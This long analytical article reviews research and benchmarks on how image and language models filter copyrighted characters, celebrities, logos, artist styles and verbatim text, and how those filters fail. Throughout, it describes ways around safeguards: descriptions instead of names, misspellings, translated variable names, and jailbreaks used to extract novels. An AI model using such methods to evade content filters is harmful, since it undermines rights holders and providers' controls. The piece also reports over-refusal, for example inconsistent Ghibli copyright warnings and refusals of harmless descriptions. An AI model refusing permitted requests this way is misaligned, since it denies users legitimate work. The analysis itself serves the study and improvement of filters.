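Chiba-Okabe and Su's method, PREGen, gets better results but needs the same detector. It starts from the observation that Mario is an unusual-looking man with a moustache. If a model draws twenty such men, most will not look like Mario, so the most typical picture of the twenty should be safe. PREGen first has a language model rewrite the user's prompt, and then produces 20 different versions of the rewrite. The image model draws a picture for each version, with the character's name and five LAION keywords as the negative prompt. PREGen then converts the pictures to embeddings and gives each picture yᵢ a score:

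score(yᵢ) = (1/19) × Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over the other 19 pictures

Here d is the distance between two pictures, defined as one minus their cosine similarity. The user receives only the picture with the lowest score of the twenty.

| Characters recognised, out of 50 | Playground v2.5 | PixArt-α | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name, no protection | 39.3 | 28.0 | 41.3 |
| By name, rewriting and negative prompt | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
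| By name, PREGen | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| By description, no protection | 13.3 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| By description, rewriting and negative prompt | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| By description, PREGen | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

For named characters, PREGen cut the remaining failures by at least half. For descriptions, few failures remained, and the differences are within the variation between runs. PREGen has to generate twenty pictures to deliver one, and it loses some further detail from the user's prompt. Because it selects the most typical picture, it will select one of Mario if most of the pictures for "an Italian plumber" look like him. The varied rewrites and the negative prompt are meant to prevent this.

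### Misspelled names

Misspelling a blocked name is another way around the filter, but it depends on a different ability. A description uses correctly spelled words that the encoder has seen many times, while a misspelled name requires the model to recover the intended word.

The older models rarely produced the right character from a misspelled name. When He and colleagues replaced one random letter in each name, Playground produced only 8 of the 50 characters. With three letters replaced, it produced 1, and most of the pictures didn't show even the right general type of character. Adding irrelevant words such as "dancing" to a correct name made little difference. A Playground user could quite easily have got a misspelled name past a blocklist, but the picture would usually have shown something else.

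Encoders split words into fragments before converting them to numbers, and a misspelled name splits into different fragments, which rarely appeared with the character in training. A misspelling matters less in a longer prompt than in one that contains only the name. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, altered 190 search queries and compared the video frames that each version retrieved from a collection of about a million. Typing errors changed the results less than paraphrases did, probably because the other words in the query still conveyed the meaning.

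A better text encoder can make a system less sensitive to changes in spelling or wording. In Tran and Rossetto's tests, a system that used a large language model as its text encoder was among the least affected by typing errors and coped best with paraphrases, but it did poorly when the researchers cut queries down to keywords. They tested image search, but *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports a similar effect in image generation. Its researchers retrained CLIP's text encoder to tolerate altered characters and put it into Stable Diffusion XL. When they altered letters in captions, the modified version's pictures matched the original captions better than the standard version's did.

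This explains how Sora 2 could refuse *Animal Crossing* and then recreate it for "crossing aminal". The filter missed the scrambled title, but a later part of OpenAI's system recognised it. That part may have been the video model's encoder, or a language model that rewrote the prompt first. OpenAI had apparently considered this problem for images. The extracted instructions for DALL·E 3 told ChatGPT to alter requests for public figures even if the user misspelled the name, and gave the example "Barake Obema", which a language model can recognise as Barack Obama.

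### Does better understanding make the filter worse?

Every improvement in a generator's understanding of language seems to weaken the filter in front of it. This is nearly true by definition for a fixed blocklist, because it stops the same prompts as before while the better generator can draw Mario from more of the prompts that get through.

Some evidence suggests that generators are getting better at drawing a subject from a description. *GIR-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) described 300 animals, plants and places without naming them, and compared each model's picture with reference photographs. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.288, Alibaba's Qwen-Image 0.429, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 0.593 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 0.689. Part of the difference may be that the higher-scoring models are better at drawing animals. All the models did better when given the name. Qwen-Image could draw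 New York's *Charging Bull* sculpture when asked for it by name, but not from an account of its sculptor and history.

Developers have a reason to close that remaining gap. *T2I-ReasonBench* (2025) tests "entity reasoning", the ability to work out what a user means from related details, because people often forget names. One of its prompts asks for the team that lifted the trophy at the 2022 World Cup. A model that learns to work out what users mean when they forget a name will also do so when they leave the name out on purpose.

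Other instructions in a prompt may also have less effect on whether better models produce a named character. Sarna and colleagues found that adding an instruction to create something original, while still naming the character, cut the rate at which Stable Diffusion 2 produced the character from 68% to 6%. The same instruction cut Stable Diffusion 3's rate only from 78% to 72%.

None of this shows that commercial services let more recognisable content through than before. In March 2026, Hoag and colleagues found such content in 27% to 28% of responses to prompts without names, and refusals in only 7% to 8%. The 27% to 28% is no higher than the older results for descriptions, but the 2026 test included logos and obscure characters, and the commercial services had filters. Hoag and colleagues did not test misspelled names.

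The inference also assumes that the filter does not improve. Filters often do lag behind generators. *InGuard* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Alibaba, points out that the need for speed pushes providers towards small language encoders for screening prompts, which limits accuracy. But the knowledge a better filter needs may already be in the system. In Li and colleagues' tests, the models that could both interpret and draw images correctly answered 87% to 97% of questions about photographs of the 300 subjects, although they drew the same subjects poorly from descriptions. One of them, BAGEL, inferred from an indirect prompt that the picture should contain the words "I Have a Dream", but failed to draw them. If a model can identify a subject before it can draw it, a filter built on that model could catch descriptions that the generator cannot yet draw.

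InGuard tries to eliminate the difference between how the filter and the generator interpret a prompt by running its prompt classifier on the embeddings that the generator will use. A second component adjusts the embeddings of risky prompts, and a third checks an estimate of the picture partway through generation. Across five image models, its safety rate was 97.9% to 98.8% on a benchmark of sexual images, gore and protected characters.

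This result is of little use for indirect anchors, though. The benchmark protects only five characters, and the prompts for them use their names. It labels descriptions of lookalikes as permitted, including "a round blue robot animal without ears", which fairly describes the Japanese cartoon cat Doraemon. A classifier trained on those labels learns to allow such prompts, even though its embeddings may place them very close to Doraemon's name.

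## How do current image services perform in systematic tests?

The incidents with ChatGPT, Designer and Sora 2 showed that users could get round a filter, but not how often. In March 2026 Hoag and colleagues at Sony AI measured this by sending the same 1,809 prompts to fourteen image models. Eleven were commercial models from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Runway and Stability AI. The other three were openly downloadable and had no filters.

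Every model produced recognisable protected content for more than a tenth of the prompts. The strictest services did much better than most others and refused nearly all prompts that named a character or celebrity, but they were much less reliable when the prompt only described one.

### The prompts

The benchmark covers 201 celebrities, cartoon characters, superheroes and villains, video game characters and company logos. They range from the world-famous, such as Mickey Mouse and Nike, to the less well known, such as the comic-book character Zatanna. Roughly half come from North America and Europe, and the rest from East and South-East Asia.

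Each of the 201 has nine prompts. One is a bare request such as "A depiction of Wonder Woman (comic superhero/villain - DC Comics)". Two more add a description of up to 60 words to that request, because earlier researchers had got past an image filter by adding detail to prompts. The other six leave out the name. They are two descriptions of about 30 words, two of about 60 words, and two lists of up to 50 keywords. Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, wrote the descriptions and keywords, and the researchers' software removed any that contained the name or a known alias.

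Llama sometimes described its subjects poorly. It mentioned Wonder Woman's tiara and lasso but gave her "long, flowing golden hair", although her hair is black. The mistake hardly mattered. The researchers show 56 attempts to draw her, one for each model with each of four kinds of prompt. Forty produced a recognisable Wonder Woman, 15 ended in a refusal, and one produced a picture without her.

Someone trying to get a particular character would probably write a better description than Llama did, and would try again after a failure. The machine-written prompts may also have made refusals more common. Some services may use language models as filters, and Hoag and colleagues warn that such filters might react more to text from another language model. The prompts contain unusual clues too, such as "real-life celebrity" in Daniel Craig's keywords, which few people would type when asking for a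 picture of a man with blue eyes.

Besides leaving out misspelled names, the benchmark has no innocent prompts, which means that it can't measure false positives directly.

### How reliable was the detector?

Each model generated up to two pictures per prompt, which made too many to check by hand. So the researchers used an openly available vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-30B, to decide whether each picture contained any recognisable character, celebrity or logo. They did not tell it which one had been requested.

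They chose this detector by testing fourteen candidates on 14,809 images that people had labelled. It had the highest accuracy, 67.7%, and the highest F1 score, 71.3%. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged images that really contain protected content, and recall is the share of images with protected content that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

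A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, which lowers its F1 score. Given the number of images of each kind in the test, these two results imply that the detector had a precision of about 61% and a recall of about 86%, and that it wrongly flagged about 48% of the images labelled as free of the target.

The detector's error rate on the benchmark itself must be lower. If it flagged 48% of harmless pictures there, it would flag at least 48% of all pictures, but it flagged only about 30% of those drawn from prompts without names. The test images were probably harder. People had labelled them by whether they showed one particular character, so a picture collected for Zatanna that showed Batman instead might count as negative, and the detector would be marked wrong for correctly finding Batman.

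The occurrence rates are therefore uncertain and may be somewhat too high. Comparisons between services are more reliable, because the same detector judged them all. Sony also owns a film studio and a games business, which gives it an interest in how well other companies protect characters, but the study's design doesn't obviously favour one service over another.

### Do services that refuse more produce less?

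The refusal rate varied far more between companies than between models from the same company. Stability AI's three services each refused about 1% of prompts, Google's three refused between 5% and 11%, and OpenAI's two refused 11% and 16%. Runway refused 31%, and Amazon's two services refused 37% and 50%. Models from the same company may well share a filter.

The table shows results for five services and one open model. The last two columns are approximate because they combine the researchers' separate figures for each category and prompt type.

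| Model | Refused, all prompts | Protected content, all prompts | Refused, no name | Protected content, no name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% | 36% | 16% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% | 16% | 13% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% | 8% | 21% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% | 13% | 33% |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 11% | 18% | 8% | 18% |
| FLUX.1-dev (open, no filter) | 0% | 34% | 0% | 28% |

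Across all fourteen models, those with higher refusal rates tended to have lower occurrence rates, with a correlation of about −0.76 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). Amazon's and Runway's models account for nearly all of that correlation. Among the other eleven models it is only about −0.15, so a service that refused 10% of prompts was hardly safer than one that refused none. Google's Imagen 4 refused 5% of prompts and had the highest occurrence rate, 49%, well above FLUX without a filter. Imagen's checks for third-party content evidently miss a lot.

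OpenAI's two models show why the refusal rate is a poor measure of protection. GPT Image 1 refused more prompts than the older DALL·E 3 but produced protected content more than twice as often. The most likely reason is that DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts, which can keep a character out of the picture without a refusal. This would explain why DALL·E 3 produced protected content about 18% of the time whether or not the prompt contained a name, while most of the other models produced it much more often from names than from descriptions.

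DALL·E 3 may also be worse at drawing characters than its successor. But the open model PixArt-Sigma, which is no better at drawing than DALL·E 3, had an occurrence rate of 35%. DALL·E 3 did about as well as Titan on this benchmark while refusing less than a quarter as many prompts.

### Logos, superheroes and celebrities

Amazon and Runway refused about 80% of the prompts that contained a name, and most of the rest were requests for logos. They refused nearly every prompt that named a character or celebrity, and adding a description to the prompt made no difference.

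These three services, however, refused only 1–2% of logo prompts, compared with roughly 30% to 70% in the other categories. Apple's logo appeared in 34 of 56 sample attempts across all the models, and only four attempts ended in a refusal. Companies may mind less about logos because people often have a good reason to show one. DALL·E 3 was the exception, refusing 24% of logo prompts, a higher share than in any other category.

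On average, the services refused superhero prompts more often than those in any other category. Both Amazon services refused more than half of them, and for Google's two Imagen models this was the only category with a refusal rate above 5%. Even so, Imagen 3 drew a recognisable character for 58% of the 60-word descriptions of superheroes. A superhero's costume is designed to be distinctive, so an image model has few other ways to draw one from a description.

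Images of celebrities were the hardest to obtain without using a name, and only 7% to 8% of prompts succeeded on average. Filters can't be the main reason, because FLUX and PixArt-Sigma have none and succeeded on only 1% to 4% of prompts. Llama's descriptions were often too general to identify one person, such as "tall and lean, with a rugged edge" for Daniel Craig.

This makes some of the refusals look like false positives. Titan refused 39% of the 60-word descriptions of celebrities, and Google's Nano Banana refused 34%. If those models resemble FLUX, most of the refused prompts would not have produced a likeness of the celebrity. An illustrator who wanted a tall, lean man with blue eyes might get the same refusal. Nano Banana's interface has no error code for blocked content, so the researchers counted its "unknown" errors as refusals.

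The results also depended on the form of the prompt. Nano Banana refused only 4% of keyword lists describing celebrities, although the prose prompts described the same people. The keyword lists produced a recognisable celebrity 16% of the time, compared with 8% for the 60-word descriptions.

Hoag and colleagues expected services to block famous names more often than obscure ones, because a company writing a blocklist is likely to start with the best-known characters. The difference was small. More popular names had a refusal rate 1.2 times as high as less popular ones, and an occurrence rate 1.7 times as high.

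This is weak evidence that blocklists cover obscure characters. Llama generated the less popular names, and a small language model is unlikely to produce any that are truly obscure. The detector can also recognise only characters it has learned, so it probably missed some of the less popular ones that the models drew correctly.

### Newer models

OpenAI has released two generations of ChatGPT Images since GPT Image 1, and most of the other models in the benchmark are also getting old. In October 2026, VN.ai, a startup that checks generative AI for copyright infringement, published a more recent test of fifteen models in the first of its quarterly reports. All fifteen produced a protected character at least once when the user had not given a name, according to Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, a Russian account of the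 findings that links to Deadline's coverage.

The finding that a service let a character through at least once shows that its filter is imperfect, but the filter could still be very good. If it failed on only 1% of attempts, a tester who made 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

It reports that Seedance 2.5, one of the fifteen, had improved noticeably since the studios' legal letters, but that descriptions could still sometimes get past its guardrails.

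VN.ai also measured what it calls brand safety, meaning whether a service puts a well-known character into a scene involving, for example, violence or drug use. Midjourney v8.1, which VN.ai ranked worst, did so for 37% of text prompts. The Chinese video model MiniMax H3 did so in 55% of cases when it started from an uploaded picture. These rates aren't comparable with Sony AI's occurrence rates, because an ordinary picture of Mickey Mouse waving would count as protected content but not as a brand-safety violation.

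VN.ai has a commercial reason to find infringement, because its parent company, ARCOS Labs (2026), which launched publicly in August, offers to help studios and other rights holders enforce their rights. This is a reason for caution about the ranking and the percentages, but less so about the basic finding, which agrees with Sony AI's results for a different set of models.

According to Фильм Про, VN.ai founder Nelson Chu thinks filters are weak because AI companies gain by allowing popular characters, which attract users and lead them to pay. He expects this to change as some developers adopt stricter standards and the others have to follow.

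### What does a strict filter achieve when the prompt has no name?

On average, the fourteen models in Sony AI's benchmark refused 7% to 8% of prompts without names and produced protected content for 27% to 28% of them. The Amazon and Runway models produced protected content for 13% to 21% of these prompts, compared with an average of about 30% for the other eleven models. Their strictness seems to help even when a prompt contains no name, but they still produce protected content at roughly 40% to 70% of the other models' average rate.

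The improvement is less impressive for Titan given that it refused 36% of the prompts without names. Of the pictures it delivered, about 25% contained protected content, close to FLUX's 28% with no filter. A filter that refused 36% of prompts at random would lower FLUX's occurrence rate from 28% to 18%, compared with Titan's 16%. On these figures, Titan's filter was only slightly better than chance at choosing which descriptions to refuse.

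This comparison assumes that Titan without its filter would behave like FLUX. Hoag and colleagues point out that measuring a filter's effect properly would require switching it off, which outsiders can't do with a commercial service. Comparing the models' results on logos is a rough substitute, because Titan hardly filters logos. Titan produced recognisable logos from about 30% of prompts that described a logo without naming it, and FLUX did so from about 32%. The two models therefore seem similarly good at turning a description into protected content, at least for logos.

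Titan's results look more like the work of a prompt filter that reacts to anything that sounds like a character than of a good output classifier. A good classifier should have kept the share of protected content among Titan's delivered pictures well below FLUX's. Titan refused 29% of the 30-word descriptions and 42% of the 60-word ones. For celebrities, doubling the length raised the refusal rate from 18% to 39%, but the share of prompts that produced a recognisable person went from 4% to 5%, so the extra refusals had no visible benefit.

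Nova Canvas did better, with protected content in only about 15% of the pictures it delivered for prompts without names. Its filter is probably not the only reason, because it refused almost no logo prompts but still drew recognisable logos only about 18% of the time. It may have learned less protected material, or have some other safeguard that doesn't show up as a refusal.

Of the services tested, Runway's refusal rate differed most between prompts that named a superhero and prompts that described one. It refused practically every request by name, but when the prompt described the superhero in 60 words, it refused 18% of the time and drew a recognisable character 43% of the time. FLUX with no filter drew one 59% of the time, so Runway's filter does fairly little to stop customers who leave out the name.

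The usefulness of a strict filter depends on who is using the service. Hoag and colleagues distinguish people who produce a protected character by accident from those who do it on purpose. Cutting the risk from about 30% to 16% helps someone who innocently describes a caped hero, because they will typically make one request and may not notice the resemblance. Someone who wants the character can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 16% chance of success, ten attempts would produce the character at least once more than 80% of the time. Some characters are much easier to obtain than others, so real attempts are not independent, but a user who sees the results also learns which descriptions work.

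## Can a filter recognise an artistic style?

Sony AI's benchmark included characters, celebrities and logos but no artistic styles, which would have been much harder to score. Hoag and colleagues' detector made many mistakes, but there was normally a right answer, because people who know Wonder Woman usually agree on whether a picture shows her. Questions about style often have no right answer, because a landscape can look a lot like Monet's work, slightly like it, or like the work of painters who admired him, and people don't agree on when resemblance becomes imitation.

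Researchers who want to measure style therefore have to choose a definition. In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) define it as the overall characteristics of an image, such as colour, brushwork and composition, that people identify with an artist or movement. They chose this definition partly because they could build a dataset on it, and acknowledge that others are possible. People disagree even about single features. In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) asked three people at a time whether a term, such as one describing brushwork, fitted a particular artwork. All three gave the same answer only 51% of the time.

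Copyright law doesn't supply a boundary either, because it generally doesn't protect an artist's style. A company that blocks a whole style is therefore mostly enforcing its own policy. Copyright can protect more specific things that people loosely call style. Josh Weigensberg, a lawyer, told the Associated Press that a generated picture might share identifiable elements with a frame of a particular film.

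### The living-artist rule

In 2023, OpenAI made DALL·E 3 refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. ChatGPT's instructions seem to have been stricter. According to the text Willison (2023) posted on his blog, ChatGPT was not to imitate any artist whose last work was less than 100 years old. This ruled out Picasso and Frida Kahlo but allowed Van Gogh and Klimt. ChatGPT had to replace an excluded artist's name with three adjectives describing the style, a movement or period, and the artist's main medium.

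OpenAI's own system was therefore replacing names with descriptions, which can work much as "video game plumber" did for Mario. Its system card shows two images of a cat, one from a prompt that includes "Picasso-inspired" and one from the same prompt without those words. The second prompt still includes "abstract features and bright, bold colors".

Users can make the same substitution themselves. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, one poster explains that a request failed because it named Alex Webb, a living photographer, and recommends describing the look in adjectives and photographic terms instead. A rule about names does not prevent a user from describing Webb's light, colours and typical subjects.

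A user can also request a style by supplying a picture instead of an artist's name. The image generator that OpenAI launched in March 2025 accepts images as inputs, so someone could upload a painting and ask for a holiday photo to match it. OpenAI says the refusal applies whenever a user "attempts to generate an image in the style of a living artist", which is broad enough to cover this. But the document introduces the problem as one of names in prompts, and it does not explain how a filter would identify the style of an uploaded image.

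OpenAI's current policy is also unclear. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) doesn't mention artists' styles. The company's user guidance, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, last updated in July 2025, has only a general ban on using other people's intellectual property in ways that violate their rights. The March 2025 document still seems to be the clearest public statement of the rule for images. The company may have become stricter about text. Moon (2026), in *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles*, reported in July that ChatGPT was declining to imitate well-known writers, including dead ones.

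### Studio Ghibli, March 2025

The best-known test of the rule came within days of the March 2025 launch, when users discovered that ChatGPT could redraw photos and internet memes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away*. Sam Altman changed his own profile picture to a Ghibli-style portrait.

Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded the studio and directed many of its best-known films, was a living artist, aged 84. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it "permits broader studio styles" (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025, *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images*). Under this policy, "in the style of Miyazaki" should fail and "in the style of Studio Ghibli" should work, although many users would expect much the same picture from either. The distinction could be defended because a studio's look is the work of many people, but that argument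 is weaker when the public identifies the studio so closely with one of them.

ChatGPT did not consistently apply the distinction between artist names and studio styles. In *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, The Decoder reported that some of its test requests for Ghibli images produced pictures and others produced copyright warnings. It suggested that the warnings came from the language model's own behaviour rather than a deliberate restriction. This seems plausible, because OpenAI had said that it allowed studio styles.

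OpenAI described the living-artist rule in the document it published on launch day, and a version had existed since DALL·E 3. Some later accounts nevertheless describe the rule as a response to the Ghibli images. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, wrote that engineers had to add it after the backlash. Jackson also reported that the rule would apply to Sora 2, whose demonstration video included the Ghibli style.

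### How well can software identify an artist?

A filter that went beyond names would have to examine the finished picture. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026) forbids contributors of AI-generated content from using artists' names in titles, keywords or prompts. Adobe can read the titles and keywords, but it can't see the prompt if the contributor made the picture elsewhere, so it has a practical reason to want a filter that examines the picture.

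Somepalli and colleagues built a widely used tool for comparing styles. They trained a network on about 512,000 captioned images so that pictures with the same artist or style in their captions received similar embeddings. They also trained it to treat flipped, rotated and resized copies of a picture as equivalent, but not copies with altered colours or blurring, because those changes affect style. To compare a new picture x with an artist's work, they used

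style similarity = f(x) · p

where f(x) is the picture's embedding and p is the average embedding of the artist's paintings. After inspecting pictures for 96 artists, they suggested that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. A filter would still need a policy for everything in between.

They then tested the network on about 80,000 artworks by 1,119 artists. For 64.6% of the test pictures, the most similar picture in the database was by the same artist, whereas random guessing would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. In a separate quiz, the network did better than 30 untrained people. But it often confused Monet with Alfred Sisley, and Picasso with Georges Braque. Most of its mistakes were between artists of the same movement, whom a style filter would most need to tell apart.

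Moayeri and colleagues got better results with fewer artists. Their classifier attributed 72.8% of single pictures correctly among 372 artists, and identified 89.3% of the artists when its predictions were combined by vote across a whole portfolio. The lower figure is more relevant to a filter, which usually has to decide about one picture at a time, whereas an artist preparing a complaint can submit a portfolio.

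Both tools did much worse on generated images. Somepalli and colleagues' network matched 24.5% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures from short prompts to the right artist, but only 5.7% of those from prompts written by real users. Moayeri and colleagues' classifier recognised about 20% of artists from sets of generated pictures. Some of the failures came from the image models, which were older ones, because a model that has learned little about an artist won't produce a recognisable imitation. The classifier did recognise a few living artists very reliably, including the photographer Cindy Sherman and the painter Jacek Yerka.

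The main successor to this work is *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025), by Su, Shechtman and colleagues, several of whom work at Adobe. They generated or collected 1.95 million images from prompts naming 110 artists, and tested whether software could infer the name from the picture. No method exceeded 91% accuracy in any single-artist test. The methods did worse on images from long prompts, which dilute the artist's influence, and worst on images from prompts that named several artists.

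Training on generated pictures helped mainly with the artists and image models in the training set. More training prompts made one of the best detectors more accurate on those artists but not on new ones. A provider could train a detector on its own model's pictures, but it would have to repeat the work for each new model and add artists one by one.

General-purpose models that can interpret images might avoid some of this retraining. In *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) asked six such models whether each of 39,530 paintings was by a given artist. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rarely accepted any attribution, even a correct one, while Mistral's Pixtral accepted most of them, including wrong ones. Van Gogh and Dalí were among the ten artists with the worst results. The question was about authenticity as well as style. All six models were also small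 and are now out of date, so today's best models would probably do much better. *StyleJudge* (2026) uses a model of this general kind to evaluate style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. This is easier than filtering, because the evaluator knows which style to look for.

### What would a style filter block?

Su and colleagues also tested whether detectors could identify when a prompt had named an artist whose work was not yet in the public domain. For one of the best detectors, the published figures imply a hit rate of about 93% and a false-alarm rate of about 8% on short prompts. On long prompts, the hit rate was about 85% and the false-alarm rate about 29%.

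Suppose that a provider used a detector like this to protect one artist, and that one picture in a thousand imitated her. Of 100,000 pictures, 100 would be imitations and 99,900 would not. If h is the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of imitations, then

other pictures blocked per imitation caught = f(1 − p) / (h × p)

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Imitations caught | Other pictures blocked | Others blocked per imitation caught |
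|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 29% | 85 | 28,971 | 341 |
| 93% | 8% | 93 | 7,992 | 86 |
| 93% | 1% | 93 | 999 | 11 |
| 93% | 0.1% | 93 | 100 | 1 |

The first two rows are probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because every picture in Su and colleagues' test came from a prompt that named an artist. A real service also handles birthday cards and photos of dogs, which are easier to clear. The figures in the last two rows are invented and optimistic, because they assume that a provider could cut false alarms that far without missing more imitations.

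The result also depends on how popular the artist is. The Chinese digital artist WLOP appeared in 166,415 of about 4.9 million Midjourney prompts, according to Creative Bloq's *New figures show which artists are most ripped off using Midjourney*, which noted that the count may not be definitive. At that rate, about 3.4%, the detector in the second row would block about 2.5 other pictures for each imitation it caught. But WLOP was the most requested illustrator in the survey, and most artists who might ask for protection are far less popular.

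According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people create more than 3 billion images a week with its models. Even the best row's false-alarm rate of 0.1% would block about 3 million of them each week to protect one artist. With 100 protected artists and independent errors, the filter would wrongly block nearly 10% of all images. In practice the errors would overlap, because an image that resembles one fantasy illustrator's work probably resembles the work of several. Illustrators who work in a similar style would then get more than their share of the refusals.

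"Wrongly" here means only that the picture didn't imitate the protected artist. Copyright generally doesn't cover style, so most of the imitations would probably be lawful too, which makes it harder to justify blocking dozens of unrelated pictures to stop one imitation.

### Is it enough to block names?

I think a rule about names is better for now. A name is easy to check, and whether an artist is alive is a matter of fact. Users can also understand why they were refused, at least when the chat model applies the rule consistently, which it did not do with Ghibli.

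Such a rule would affect many requests. In a sample of 10,000 Midjourney prompts, Su and colleagues found that 25.5% named at least one artist. They also compared pictures that Stable Diffusion XL generated from the same prompt with and without an artist's name. The average similarity was 0.57 for short prompts and 0.74 for long ones, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. Removing the name therefore changes the picture more for someone who types only a subject and an artist than for someone who also describes the look they want at length.

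Su and colleagues found that an artist's name often had little or no effect on the style of images from the newer models Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, perhaps because the developers had filtered the training data. They thought the models might still be able to reproduce a style from a description. For models like these, a blocklist of artists would cause refusals without preventing much imitation.

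Artists have objected to the use of both their names and their work. Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy painter who is suing Midjourney, complained in 2023 that anyone could make something "in a matter of five seconds using my name". Blocking artists' names addresses at least that complaint. Karla Ortiz, an artist who is suing other AI image companies, called the Ghibli images exploitation and accused OpenAI of using the studio's name, work and reputation to promote its products. OpenAI could address part of her objection by blocking studio names too. But she also objects to companies building products on artists' work without regard for their livelihoods, which a filter does not address.

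## Can any filter on a model's output be complete?

Style is hard to filter partly because nobody can say exactly where imitation begins. Word-for-word copying is easier to filter, because a company can define it precisely and a computer can check for it without judgement. Verbatim copying is therefore a good test of whether a filter that enforces a clear rule without error can keep protected material out of a model's output.

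### A filter that blocked every exact copy

Language models memorise parts of their training text and sometimes reproduce long passages of it. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter to stop this. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates according to their probabilities. Before each choice, the filter checked whether a candidate would complete a ten-token sequence that appeared in the training data. If so, it set that candidate's probability to zero, so the model chose another.

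The training data was 825 gigabytes, far too much to search at every step, so the researchers stored its sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that occasionally produces a false match but never misses a sequence it stores. They included only sequences that occurred at least ten times, because models mostly memorise repeated text.

Despite the filter, the model still produced memorised text with slight changes. When the filter blocked the next word of a passage, the model often substituted something close, such as "&" for "and", a misspelling or different punctuation, and then continued with the original. Changing one token in every ten is enough to get past the filter, so nine-tenths of a passage can remain intact.

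Ippolito and colleagues tested the filter on four openly available GPT-Neo models. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and compared the next 50 tokens with the original, using a standard measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. Larger models produced closer copies without the filter, but with it the average score stayed near 0.6 for every model size. The researchers counted anything above 0.75 as a near-copy, so the filter helped a fair amount, but 0.6 is still a lot of overlap for text that is supposed to be new. Some of the overlap may come from rarer passages that the filter did not cover.

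In a separate measurement without the filter, they counted near-copies as well as exact ones and found up to twice as many memorised passages. A filter for exact copies would have missed the extra ones. They chose the 0.75 threshold for near-copies by looking at examples, and warn that it probably catches some passages that people would not call copies and misses some that they would.

GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had a similar weakness. It had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. With this option on, Copilot would not complete a famous square-root function from the video game *Quake*. When the researchers translated the variable names in their prompt into French, Copilot wrote out the function with French names.

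A provider could also block near-copies, but it would have to define them. Readers have different standards for copied prose and copied code, and each new definition leaves out some alteration nobody has thought of yet. Ippolito and colleagues expected this to get harder as models became more capable, because a better model can disguise a passage in more ways.

### Whole books from commercial chatbots

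The GPT-Neo models are now of mainly historical interest, since the largest had only 6 billion parameters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four much stronger commercial models in August and September 2025, by trying to recover the text of thirteen well-known books. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter novel. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost word for word. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.)

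| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the main run | Jailbreak used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

These are single runs with different settings for each model, so they do not show which model was safest. Most runs with other books recovered 10% or less, and the companies have since released newer models. But Claude also reproduced nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, and even the 4% from GPT-4.1 came to about 3,200 words. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after the models' training data ended and could not get any model to continue it.

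At least one of the services, Google's, had an output filter for copied text. It sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to documentation on guardrails against reciting copyrighted material, but the researchers still recovered three-quarters of the novel.

The copies were close to exact for thousands of words at a time, so a filter like the one from 2022 would probably have broken most of them up. The providers almost certainly had access to a copy of Harry Potter to compare the output with. They may have decided that such a strict filter would cost too much or block too many legitimate quotations. Whatever the reason, commercial filters for copied text were well short of what was technically possible. Even a provider with the strictest possible filter of this kind would still have to deal with altered copies, which require a rule that doesn't depend on the exact words.

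### Rules about strings and rules about meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, examined whether any filter could enforce such a rule. They describe a filter as a function f that takes a string of text x and returns a permitted string:

f(x) = x, if x is in P

f(x) = x′, otherwise

P is the set of strings the provider permits, and x′ is a permitted substitute such as "I am unable to answer". Syntactic filtering defines P by a string's characters, so P might contain every string without the word "Mario". Semantic filtering defines P by a string's meaning, so P might contain every text that does not explain how to commit a crime.

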